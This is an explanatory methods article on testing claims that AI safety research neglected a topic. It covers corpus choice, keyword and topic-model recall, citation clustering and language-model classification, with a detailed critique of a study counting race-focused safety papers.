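# How to Establish That a Research Field Overlooked a Topic

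## What it means to say that a field overlooked a topic

A neglect claim is a statement that a research field gave a topic no attention, or less than it warranted. For example, in *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that the companies and technical researchers working on AI safety have largely overlooked two harms of relying too heavily on AI systems. One is deskilling, in which people who hand their thinking to an AI assistant lose practice at it and, in time, some of the ability. The other is addiction, in which users become attached to an assistant and dependent on it. They add that both harms already receive considerable attention from journalists and from academics outside the field.

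Other critics have made similar-sounding claims. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety research leaves out anti-Blackness, by which they mean both discrimination against Black people and the habits of thought that cast them as less than human. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that global debates on AI safety have not meaningfully included African perspectives. But "overlooked" can mean several things, and evidence that settles whether a field overlooked a topic in one sense may be irrelevant to whether it did so in another.

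### AI safety as a field

AI safety researchers seek to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, and one could define the field as exactly the projects with that aim. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition simple and appealing but argue that it fits badly with how many people in the field think and talk about their work. Much recent discussion uses a narrower sense, in which AI safety is about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to that narrowing and want the term to also cover everyday engineering problems, such as making a system robust to deliberately misleading inputs.

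How critics define a field affects which topics they can say it neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard treat discrimination and hate speech as one of the main areas of AI safety work. Silva and Oduro assign discrimination to a separate field, AI ethics, and reserve "AI safety" for research that protects highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of human control. Chalkidis and Søgaard would therefore count a paper on racist output from a chatbot as evidence that AI safety researchers care about discrimination, while Silva and Oduro would probably classify the same paper as AI ethics.

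Estimates of the field's size are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of whom do technical research. The same author estimated a total of 400 for 2022. Most of these people work in a few hubs, mainly in the United States and Britain, where the field's funders and laboratories are also concentrated. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, another LessWrong post, names San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington.

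Many of the researchers work for AI companies or non-profits, and fewer work for universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a tight social circle in which colleagues, funders and friends overlap. Many of the funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Transformer gets most of its own money from one of those funders. A talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy calls the same group an "epistemic community" with members in the technology industry, academia and policy organisations.

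These people publish some of their work at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. They publish much more as grey literature, which is writing issued outside journals and conferences. It includes preprints (papers posted online before peer review), reports on company websites, and posts on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers, warn that such a review misses a significant portion of the field.

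Researchers have some knowledge, called unpublished awareness, that they do not put into the texts a study searches. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Other researchers do not want to spend the time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see writing papers as standing around.

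### Five statements in one

Someone who says that AI safety researchers overlooked a topic may be asserting any of the following:

- The field published little on the topic.
- The field published less on the topic than it warranted.
- The field's members did not know of the topic.
- People outside the field raised the topic first.
- A field with different people in it would have raised the topic sooner.

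Critics often make several of these claims without separating them. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that technical researchers publish little on deskilling and that it deserves more. Both points could be true even if every researcher knew about it. *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives*, from the think tank Brookings, goes further by arguing that narrow approaches to AI safety miss insights that more inclusive ones could produce, which is a claim about what other people would have noticed. *There should be more AI safety hubs* raises a similar worry from inside the field, that researchers may fall into groupthink and pursue fewer new ideas when too many of them live in the same place. The post also concedes that the benefits of concentration may outweigh this.

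An invented example shows that the five statements depend little on one another. A company releases software that reads electricity meters from photographs. On the morning of the release, an AI safety researcher tries it on her own meter, finds that it mistakes a 1 for a 7 when the glass is scratched, and posts a warning on a forum. Her colleagues read it, the company adds a check within the week, and the few customers who overpaid get their money back. Nobody writes about the fault again. Years later, someone searches everything the field has published and finds only one short post about it.

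The statement that the field published little on the fault is true, but the other four are false. The fault warranted only one post, because the harm was small and the repair worked. Members of the field knew about it, and nobody outside had raised it earlier. Different researchers would not have raised it much sooner, because they had no software to test before that morning.

Small changes to the story would make other statements true. Suppose the repair had failed and millions of households had overpaid for years. One post would then have been far too little, even though the whole field had read it. Or suppose a consumer group in Lisbon had complained about the fault during a trial a month before the release. Outsiders would then have been first, but the researchers in London would still have known about the fault and given it as much attention as it needed. The date of the complaint wouldn't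 show whether a field with members in Lisbon would have picked it up sooner, since those researchers might have been busy with something else.

### Undone science

Sociologists of science call gaps of this kind "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for research that funders and scientists ignore, leave incomplete or decline to fund, although social movements or other civil society groups say it could bring broad benefit. The idea builds on a 2007 work by co-author David Hess about missing knowledge that would have helped such groups challenge an industry or a government.

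Frickel and colleagues argue that research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups because it has become complicated and expensive, and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. They stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites disagree with one another, and some projects need no outside money.

Calling research "undone" implies that somebody should have done it. Scientists leave almost every conceivable question unstudied, and nobody complains about most of them. The label applies only where a group thinks the answer would be worth having, and other groups may not agree. Frickel and colleagues draw here on the sociologist Matthias Gross, who separates several kinds of ignorance, including "nonknowledge", which covers known gaps that people consider worth filling, and "negative knowledge", which covers matters they consider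 dangerous or not worth pursuing. The same gap can be nonknowledge to a social movement and negative knowledge to the scientists the movement lobbies.

In breast cancer research, for example, some campaigners want much more work on environmental causes. Frickel and colleagues suggest that most breast cancer advocates, along with the dominant research networks, may see that work as not worth pursuing. Both sides could agree on how many papers exist and still disagree about whether anything is missing. Campaigners can also want a field to do less research, as animal rights groups do with some experiments, so a topic can get too much attention as well as too little.

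Claims about AI involve the same judgement. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) coins the term "trajectory neglect" for cases where safety researchers prioritise vivid catastrophes and single bad outputs and underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. Showing that a harm has been underestimated requires some view of how serious it is. The paper accepts this requirement at least in part, since it asks assessors to specify what counts as an adverse outcome, examine how that outcome relates to AI use, and leave both the standard and the evidence open to scrutiny.

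A gap may also persist because nobody can fill it. In a dispute over industrial chlorine compounds in the Great Lakes region, environmental groups argued that regulators could never test the thousands of substances one at a time. Frickel and colleagues call such work "undoable science". Chalkidis and Søgaard see a milder form of this difficulty in their own subject, where an offensive reply is visible in a single output but measuring a loss of skill may require following a user across many conversations. A shortage of papers is therefore weaker evidence of neglect when the topic is hard to study.

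### Not knowing and setting aside

A field may publish nothing on a topic because nobody in it has thought of the topic, or because people thought of it and chose to work on something else. Gross uses "nescience" for the deeper kind of ignorance, in which people do not even know that there is something they do not know. Other omissions are deliberate. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India, names the long-term erosion of human cognition but excludes it as one of several risks that remain speculative in India at present. Chalkidis and Søgaard leave socioeconomic and environmental risks out of their study and say that they do not mean to play them down. They also suggest reasons for the neglect of deskilling, which they describe as largely their own perception. These reasons, which include commercial incentives and the appeal of problems on which progress comes easily, mostly explain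 why people who knew of deskilling might still pass it over. Silva and Oduro say that the exclusion of anti-Blackness is "not an accident". They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who knew of bias and discrimination but judged AI much smarter than humans to be a more serious threat. One of Frickel's co-authors interviewed scientists who had dropped certain lines of work out of fear, after activists went after their colleagues. The distinction matters because a critic can cure ignorance by pointing the topic out, while someone who has already weighed the topic and set it aside needs a reason to rank it higher. Counting papers or following citations is not enough to tell these cases apart, because the topic is absent from the literature in all of them.

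### Which evidence bears on which statement

A count can support the claim that a field published little on a topic. Counting requires a corpus, the set of texts that represents the field's output, and a way to sort those texts by subject. For AI safety, a corpus of only conference papers would have missed the forum post about the electricity meters.

To show that a field published less than a topic warranted, one needs, in addition to a publication count, an outside measure such as recorded harm and an argument that this measure is the right one. People who disagree about values will sometimes disagree about the measure, and more data on publications will not resolve that disagreement.

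Whether a field's members knew of a topic is a question about people, so the best evidence comes from surveys, interviews and internal documents. Published texts can also prove awareness. One dated post can refute the claim that nobody in the field knew, but not the claim that most people didn't, so it matters which claim the critic is making. Published texts are much weaker evidence of ignorance, which has to be inferred from what the surviving texts leave out (an argument from silence).

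To establish who raised a topic first, an investigator uses dated texts to compare the earliest clear statement from outside the field with the earliest from inside it, and can then follow citations to see whether one group learned of the topic from the other. The investigator must decide who counts as an outsider, which is hard when the field's members are spread across companies, universities and policy organisations. The investigator must also decide how specific a statement has to be, since a vague early worry about machines making people lazy may not be the same as a warning about deskilling from AI assistants.

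The claim that a different field would have raised the topic sooner is the hardest to test, because it concerns events that did not happen. Testing it requires counterfactual attribution, which means estimating what people would have found, and when, if a given person or group had been absent or present. The closest thing to direct evidence is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who can take part in a field and researchers compare what the field studied before and after. It also helps if separate groups made the same finding independently, since this suggests that the finding did not depend on any one of them.

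## Counting papers by topic

The simplest claim of neglect is that a field published little on a topic. Testing this claim requires topic mapping, which means sorting a corpus of papers by subject and counting the papers on each. The researcher chooses the corpus, defines the topic, classifies every paper, checks the classifications against human readers' judgments, and reports each subject's share of the total with an uncertainty interval. A mistake at any step can make a topic look rarer than it is.

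### The steps of a count

Statistical studies of publications usually gather papers by searching an academic database for keywords. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, avoided this because AI terms now appear in papers from so many disciplines. They instead used the 80,814 main-track papers accepted at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. This gives the count a clear denominator but leaves out work published elsewhere.

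The topic's definition has to be precise enough that two people applying it classify papers the same way. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote one. Analysts labelled articles using a draft definition, and the observatory revised the wording over several rounds. The final rules exclude, for example, an article on an unrelated subject that ends with a short impact assessment.

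Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search or classifier finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. If a search returns 100 papers with 79% precision and 20% recall, 79 of them are relevant. Those 79 are a fifth of the relevant papers in the corpus, so the true total is about 395.

Low recall does more damage when it differs between topics, as it usually does. If a field has published 100 papers on each of two topics, a search might find 90 papers on the first, which has a standard name, but only 30 on the second, which goes by several names. The second topic would then seem to have received a third as much attention as the first.

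Precision is easy to check by reading the papers the search returned. Recall is harder to check, because it requires reading papers the search did not return, and most of those are irrelevant. If one in a thousand of them is about the topic, a reader must go through a thousand, on average, to find one.

Results are usually clearer as shares of all papers than as raw counts, because conferences grow. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that went from 20 papers to 100 over those years would have grown fivefold while its share fell from 0.8% to 0.5%.

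### Keywords

The oldest way to classify documents is to search them for words. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested this method on almost 40,000 documents that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers had said that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they kept asking for more searches until they stated in writing that they believed they had that many.

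Blair and Maron then estimated how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the unretrieved documents would have contained almost no relevant ones. They instead sampled from the parts of the collection where they expected the highest share of relevant documents, and gave the samples to the lawyers, who did not know that the searches had not retrieved them. On average, the searches had found at most 20% of the relevant documents.

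The lawyers overestimated their success because they saw only the documents the searches returned, about four-fifths of which were relevant. Blair and Maron blame the low recall on an assumption behind all full-text searching, that people can foresee the exact words useful documents will contain.

*Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) reports an experiment showing that people are bad at thinking up keywords, recalling only a few of those they would easily recognise as good. In the experiment, 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, were asked for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, from 10,000 Twitter posts. The median list had eight words. Together they listed 149 different words, two-thirds of which appeared on only one list, and no two lists were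 the same. Almost all the words looked relevant once somebody had suggested them.

In a second exercise, about the Boston Marathon bombing, King and colleagues used each participant's list to collect posts and then measured how positive or negative the posts were on average. The result depended heavily on whose list they used. Part of the problem is that people who disagree about a subject often name it differently. Supporters of gay marriage now often call it "marriage equality", so a search for "gay marriage" will miss more of their posts than their opponents' posts. The same problem could distort a claim that a field neglected a topic. A critic from outside the field who searches for the outsiders' term will find the outsiders' papers and miss those in which the field's members use a different term.

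Merging variant names helps, but someone has to decide which variants belong together. Khanbayov and Kurban count about 1,296 papers under the label "large language models" in 2025. When they count every paper with a keyword containing "language model", they get 3,720 for the same year and conferences.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples tend to do better than hand-picked keywords. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) compared the two on records that officials might be entitled to withhold from the public, and the classifiers did consistently better. One reviewer chose keywords before reading any records, then labelled some of them. Of the words that a classifier trained on those labels relied on most heavily, only "option" was among the reviewer's keywords.

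*FOMO* (2021), a paper on legal searches, describes two review teams that each found about half of the relevant documents (49% and 54%) but disagreed about which documents those were. It still concludes that the documents a reasonable search misses are unlikely to contain anything new. That may reassure a lawyer who wants to know what a set of documents contains, but it is less helpful for counting papers, because the missed half may include every paper on a rare topic.

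### Statistical topic models

A topic model needs no list of words in advance. The most common kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words, each with a probability. A program adjusts the mixtures and probabilities to fit the texts, and a person then names each topic after reading its most probable words. Khanbayov and Kurban describe topic models as better at discovering themes nobody had thought to look for, and keywords as better at coping with differences in terminology between disciplines.

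Topic models can miss rare subjects. The analyst usually chooses the number of topics, and a model with 50 topics and 70,000 papers will average 1,400 papers per topic. A subject with 80 papers probably won't get its own topic. Its papers will end up in a larger one, such as fairness, and someone reading the list of topics could easily conclude that nobody works on the subject. Giving the model a few keywords for the subject makes this less likely, but brings back the difficulty of choosing them.

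### Citation clusters

Papers that cite the same earlier work are often about the same thing, whatever words they use. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) describes two standard ways to map papers by their citations. In bibliographic coupling, the strength of the link between two papers is the number of references they share. Direct citation links two papers if one cites the other. An algorithm then divides the papers into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.

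*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is one of the earlier maps of AI safety research. Toner and Acharya worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that had a citation map of the world's scientific literature. They looked for work on robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a system works inside) and reward learning (having a system infer what people want from it).

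They began with keywords and selected every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers used one and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and discarded any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. The low starting threshold lets the method catch papers that discuss a topic under another name, since up to 95% of a cluster's papers could lack the keywords and still be counted. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, a later study of research on trustworthy AI, used citation clusters for the same reason.

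The discarded clusters also contained relevant papers. Toner and Acharya estimated the relevant share of each, to within about ten percentage points. Multiplying those shares by cluster size gives roughly 530 interpretability papers in the five clusters they dropped, against 4,200 in the two they kept. Recall for interpretability was therefore probably no better than 89%, even without counting clusters that never reached the shortlist. The estimates are shaky, since the relevant share of one reward-learning cluster of 1,352 papers is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix, a difference of more than 300 papers.

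The criteria also excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI because it was not mainly technical research on one of the three areas. The cluster included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), two of the best-known works on the dangers of advanced AI. Toner and Acharya found the cluster during their search and described it in an appendix. Someone who counted only the eight clusters could have concluded that AI safety researchers hardly discuss superintelligence.

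Most of the robustness papers Toner and Acharya found were about adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a system. They suggest that the prestige of this topic may have drawn researchers away from related problems. But their keywords included "adversarial example" and not "distributional shift", the term for conditions that differ from those a system was trained on. They left out the second term because it appears throughout machine learning. Researchers may have neglected the related problems, or the search may have missed more of the papers about them.

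Clusters suit some subjects better than others, because most maps put each paper in only one cluster even if it has several topics. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024), in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, tested this on 2.9 million biomedical papers by checking whether those with the same US National Library of Medicine subject heading fell into the same few clusters. Diseases did best, and places did worst under all 45 settings they tried for citation maps. The best and worst categories were the same when they clustered papers by wording instead of by citations. Papers about a country end up scattered among clusters about other things. If the same is true of AI research, a citation map is a poor tool for checking whether the field has neglected Africa.

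Citation maps also change as new papers cite old ones. CSET redrew its map after Toner and Acharya did their analysis but before it was published, and none of their eight clusters remained unchanged.

### Language models

A language model can classify a paper by checking its title and abstract against a written definition. Silva and Oduro chose this method over keywords because the relevant words have several meanings. In AI research, "alignment" can mean matching human values or lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. A language model can usually distinguish these meanings from context, and it can identify a topic under an unfamiliar name.

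Language models seem to be worse at inventing categories of papers than at describing existing ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez took 100 published analyses of research fields and asked language models to describe the clusters of papers in each, with varying amounts of help. The models were unreliable when they had to form the clusters themselves and did better when an algorithm had already formed them.

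A language model will miss a paper if the definition in its instructions excludes it or if the abstract does not mention the topic. Its mistakes are also harder to fix than those of a keyword list, where a researcher can see which word is missing and add it. Its answers can also vary between runs. Silva and Oduro used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so the same model might classify a borderline paper differently on a second attempt.

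### Race in AI safety papers

Silva and Oduro used language models to test their claim that AI safety research leaves out anti-Blackness. They collected the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. After dropping 54 without a usable abstract, they had 69,290. About 76% came from four machine-learning conferences, 21% from three on natural language processing, and 2.5% from three on AI ethics and society.

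In the first stage, a model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases, because the second stage could not recover papers dropped in the first. This stage kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. In the second stage, a related model reread these papers and judged whether ethics or safety was a main goal of each paper or only a side note. It confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

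For each confirmed paper, the model also had to copy out the phrase in the abstract that showed how the paper dealt with race, and then rate race as central, substantial, incidental or absent. Silva and Oduro call a paper race-focused if the model rated race central or substantial, and 254 papers met that standard.

Before presenting the results, they set out three expectations based on the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. For each expectation, they named a result that would refute it.

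Silva and Oduro expected research on racial harm to stay out of the places where safety researchers publish. This expectation would fail if race-focused papers rose alongside safety papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. Safety papers went from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Race-focused ethics papers went from 17 to 69 and stayed between 5% and 7% of ethics research. Silva and Oduro conclude that the expectation holds, but the case is less clear because they did not say how large a rise would count against it. Race-focused papers increased fourfold while the ten conferences together grew less than threefold, so their share of all accepted papers also rose, from 0.24% to 0.34%, though far more slowly than the share of safety papers.

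They also expected safety researchers to rely on measurements of models and to make little use of evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. Similar rates of use in safety and ethics papers would have refuted this. Instead, 1.1% of safety papers used data from participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers, and the gaps for deployed systems and audits were of similar size. This result concerns methods and does not by itself show anything about race, although the papers that named Black communities used such evidence more often than ethics papers in general.

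Finally, they expected researchers to describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem, even when a safety measure caused it. This expectation would fail if papers described the harm in safety terms, but only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers did. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, 6 of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers did.

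### Checking the labels

To see how far these labels could be trusted, Silva and Oduro gave the same instructions to a language model from a different developer and had it classify samples of the papers again. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

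A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The results varied a great deal between labels.

| What the models had to decide | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper for the second stage | 98% | 0.89 |
| Ethics or safety is a main goal | 85% | 0.46 |
| The abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| The paper is race-focused | 98% | 0.75 |
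| The abstract names Black communities | nearly 100% | 0.91 |
| The vocabulary used for racial harm | 96% | 0.46 |

The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was a main goal, but their kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is roughly 0.46. Chance agreement is high because most papers meet this criterion, and two coders who nearly always answer yes will often agree even without reading the papers. Kappa is lowered in the same way for vocabulary, where both models chose "ethics" for 230 of the 245 papers they compared. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one answer dominates. It is 0.79 for the main-goal label and 0.95 for vocabulary.

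Kappa measures agreement, and two models can make the same mistake. The human check does not rule this out, because it covered only the 124 papers on which the models disagreed about an important label. One author read those papers and sided with the study's own model on 96 of 131 labels (73%). Nobody checked a random sample of the papers on which the models agreed, whereas Blair and Maron did sample the documents their searches had left behind. The check did provide some evidence about missed papers. In the first stage, every error it found was a paper the model had wrongly kept. For the label on naming Black communities, all four errors were papers the study had missed, some of which referred to those communities indirectly with phrases such as "dark-skinned patients".

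### What a count of zero shows

The underlying rate may be above zero even if a search finds no safety papers that name Black communities. If each safety paper independently has probability p of naming them, the chance that none of n papers does so is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a count of zero becomes. When n is large, that chance falls to 5% at a p of about 3/n. For 2,182 papers, this is 0.14%, or about three papers in a set of that size.

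Silva and Oduro give an upper bound of 0.18% because they use the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion. For a count of zero, its upper limit is approximately 3.84/n. This is higher than the limit from the 3/n rule mostly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the 3/n rule allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end only.

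Both calculations assume that the classifier detected every paper that named Black communities. If its recall is r, the chance that a given paper names them and is counted is p × r, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × r).

| Recall | Upper bound by the 3/n rule | Upper bound by the Wilson method | Papers out of 2,182 (3/n rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14% | 0.18% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.15% | 0.20% | 3 |
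| 50% | 0.27% | 0.35% | 6 |
| 20% | 0.69% | 0.88% | 15 |

The four missed papers suggest that recall for this label is at most about 95% (77 of at least 81 papers), which barely changes the bound. Recall could be far lower for safety papers that discuss Black communities anywhere in their text, because the models read only titles and abstracts. If one in five of those papers names Black communities in the abstract, the last row of the table applies. Even then, fewer than 1% of safety papers would discuss them.

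Applying any of these intervals here is odd, because they describe the uncertainty from drawing a sample, and Silva and Oduro collected practically every main-track paper from the ten conferences. The number of those papers that name Black communities has no sampling error. The interval makes sense only if it describes some wider process, such as the papers that similar researchers might write next year. For the papers already published, the uncertainty comes from how the models classified them, which the intervals do not cover, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge.

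### How much depends on the definition of safety

The most serious difficulty is how the topics are defined. Silva and Oduro instructed the models to put research on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems, so a shortage of safety papers on race is to be expected. They admit that the result is "partly true by construction" and defend the narrow definition by saying that AI companies use it in their own safety policies. ETO's definition of AI safety, by contrast, includes undesired bias.

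To avoid this problem, they offer three measures that they say do not depend on how the models classified a paper: how often safety papers mention race, what terms papers use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear.

The number of safety papers that mention race depends on which papers are classified as safety. The rule on social bias removes the papers most likely to discuss race, including some about safety measures. Silva and Oduro cite papers which found that filters for toxic language and attempts to align models with human values harmed users from racial minorities, particularly speakers of African American English. The classifying models labelled these papers as ethics. They also gave that label to a 2025 paper by Becerra Sandoval and Jing, *Rethinking AI Safety*, which draws on the history of community work on road safety, mentions Black communities and presents its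 argument as one about safety. Reclassifying that paper as safety would raise the count from zero to one.

The count of zero is therefore fragile, but the rate would stay low even if one moved all 77 papers that name Black communities from ethics to safety, including the many that have little to do with safety. Those 77 papers would make up 3.4% of the enlarged safety class. The claim that safety papers at these conferences rarely name Black communities in their abstracts is much better supported than the claim that they never do.

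The count of race-focused papers that use safety vocabulary depends less on the classification, since it includes papers from both classes. But the model that judged the vocabulary was given each paper's class, ethics or safety, which might have influenced its answers. The second model was given the same information, so the agreement between them cannot rule this out. Running the question again without the class would show whether it matters. The low kappa is a smaller worry, because the two models' answers differed on only 11 papers, and the human reader agreed with the study's model on all of them. Even if all 11 had used safety vocabulary, the total would have risen from 3 to 14 out of 254, or 5.5%.

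The meaning of the vocabulary count is less certain. The count shows that research on the two subjects uses different words, but researchers have long called racial disparities "bias" and "unfairness", and an author who uses those words might still consider the harm a safety issue.

The study did not need a model to determine where each paper appeared. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of the corpus but 139 of the 254 race-focused papers, or 55%. The classification still affects which papers are counted, because the second stage coded race only in papers that the first stage had classified under ethics or safety. A study of how well face recognition works for people of different races might have been classified under reliability and therefore left out. Such papers are more likely to appear at machine-learning conferences, so including them would lower the 55% figure, but they could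 hardly remove the imbalance. The ethics conferences' share of race-focused papers would fall to 2.5%, their share of the corpus, only if the study had missed more than 5,000 race-focused papers at the other seven conferences.

The venue count is the most reliable of the three measures but the least specific to AI safety, because ethics researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences also seldom write about race. Only 30 of the 3,307 confirmed safety and ethics papers at the four machine-learning conferences focused on race. A more direct test would have a model look for race in all 69,290 abstracts, without telling it how any paper was classified, and then calculate the share of safety papers that mention race under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety.

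## How the choice of texts changes the answer

Silva and Oduro counted papers at ten conferences. Other researchers have used different texts and definitions of "AI safety research", and their totals range from a few hundred papers to tens of thousands. A critic who says the field neglected a topic is relying on one of these corpora or on an informal one, such as the papers they happen to have read. The same topic can be common in one corpus and missing from another.

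### Four studies of the field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and ended up with 383 papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and found 1,178 on safety and reliability. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, has estimated that about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety appeared over five years.

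ETO's total has since grown. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, a period one year longer than the earlier total covered. On ETO's *AI safety* page, the 11,829 articles with an American author make up 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024.

| Study | Texts searched | What counts as safety | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases up to November 2023, plus papers traced from 11 influential ones | Work with a stated aim of making AI safe | 383 |
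| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Alignment, robustness, interpretability, catastrophic risk | 6,442, including ethics |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Work on reducing harm or improving reliability, including bias | 1,178 |
| ETO | Articles with an English title or abstract | Robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, but usually not policy or privacy | About 30,000, later 45,000 |

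The choice of texts affected both how many papers these researchers found and what they concluded. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report that the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors and unusual values in the data a system receives. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes the few papers about existential risk. The two researchers cite this range of work to argue for a broad definition of AI safety.

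Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favoured this result. Every paper from the databases had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and machine-learning researchers often call a method robust if it copes with bad data. The databases do not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe as central places for discussing AI safety in some communities. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, and 85% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro later confirmed came out in 2024 or 2025. The finding is sound for the peer-reviewed literature of its time, but weak evidence of what most safety researchers worry about.

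Strauss and colleagues kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "generative model", so they would have found few papers on noisy data even if many existed. In their corpus, companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers deal with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, where Strauss and colleagues expect released products to do harm.

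The share of AI research that concerns safety varies just as much. It is about 2% according to ETO, 3.1% in Silva and Oduro's corpus, and 12.5% among the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, classified every paper accepted at three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and found a share of 4.2%. ETO has one of the broadest definitions of safety but the lowest share, because its total for AI research includes applications of AI in other fields. Medical applications alone make up roughly a tenth of that total, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A writer can therefore make safety look neglected or well supplied by choosing which share to quote, without misreporting any number.

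Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They classified authors as safety or ethics if their papers matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two authors from the same camp. If safety and ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half.

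But 51% of the 4,564 authors in this network were mixed, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every link between the two camps, these shares imply 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

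The three published figures fit together exactly with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the people who had published on both subjects or assigned each of them to one group. If they dropped these people, the figure leaves out half of the total and describes only those who had kept to one subject.

### The same papers under two definitions

Studies with different corpora can disagree for many reasons. Silva and Oduro removed most of them by comparing labels on the same papers. They matched 4,317 papers between their own corpus and that of the 2026 version of Roytburg and Miller's study, which has a separate category for explainability. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's first-stage model classified the papers in each of Roytburg and Miller's categories.

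| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

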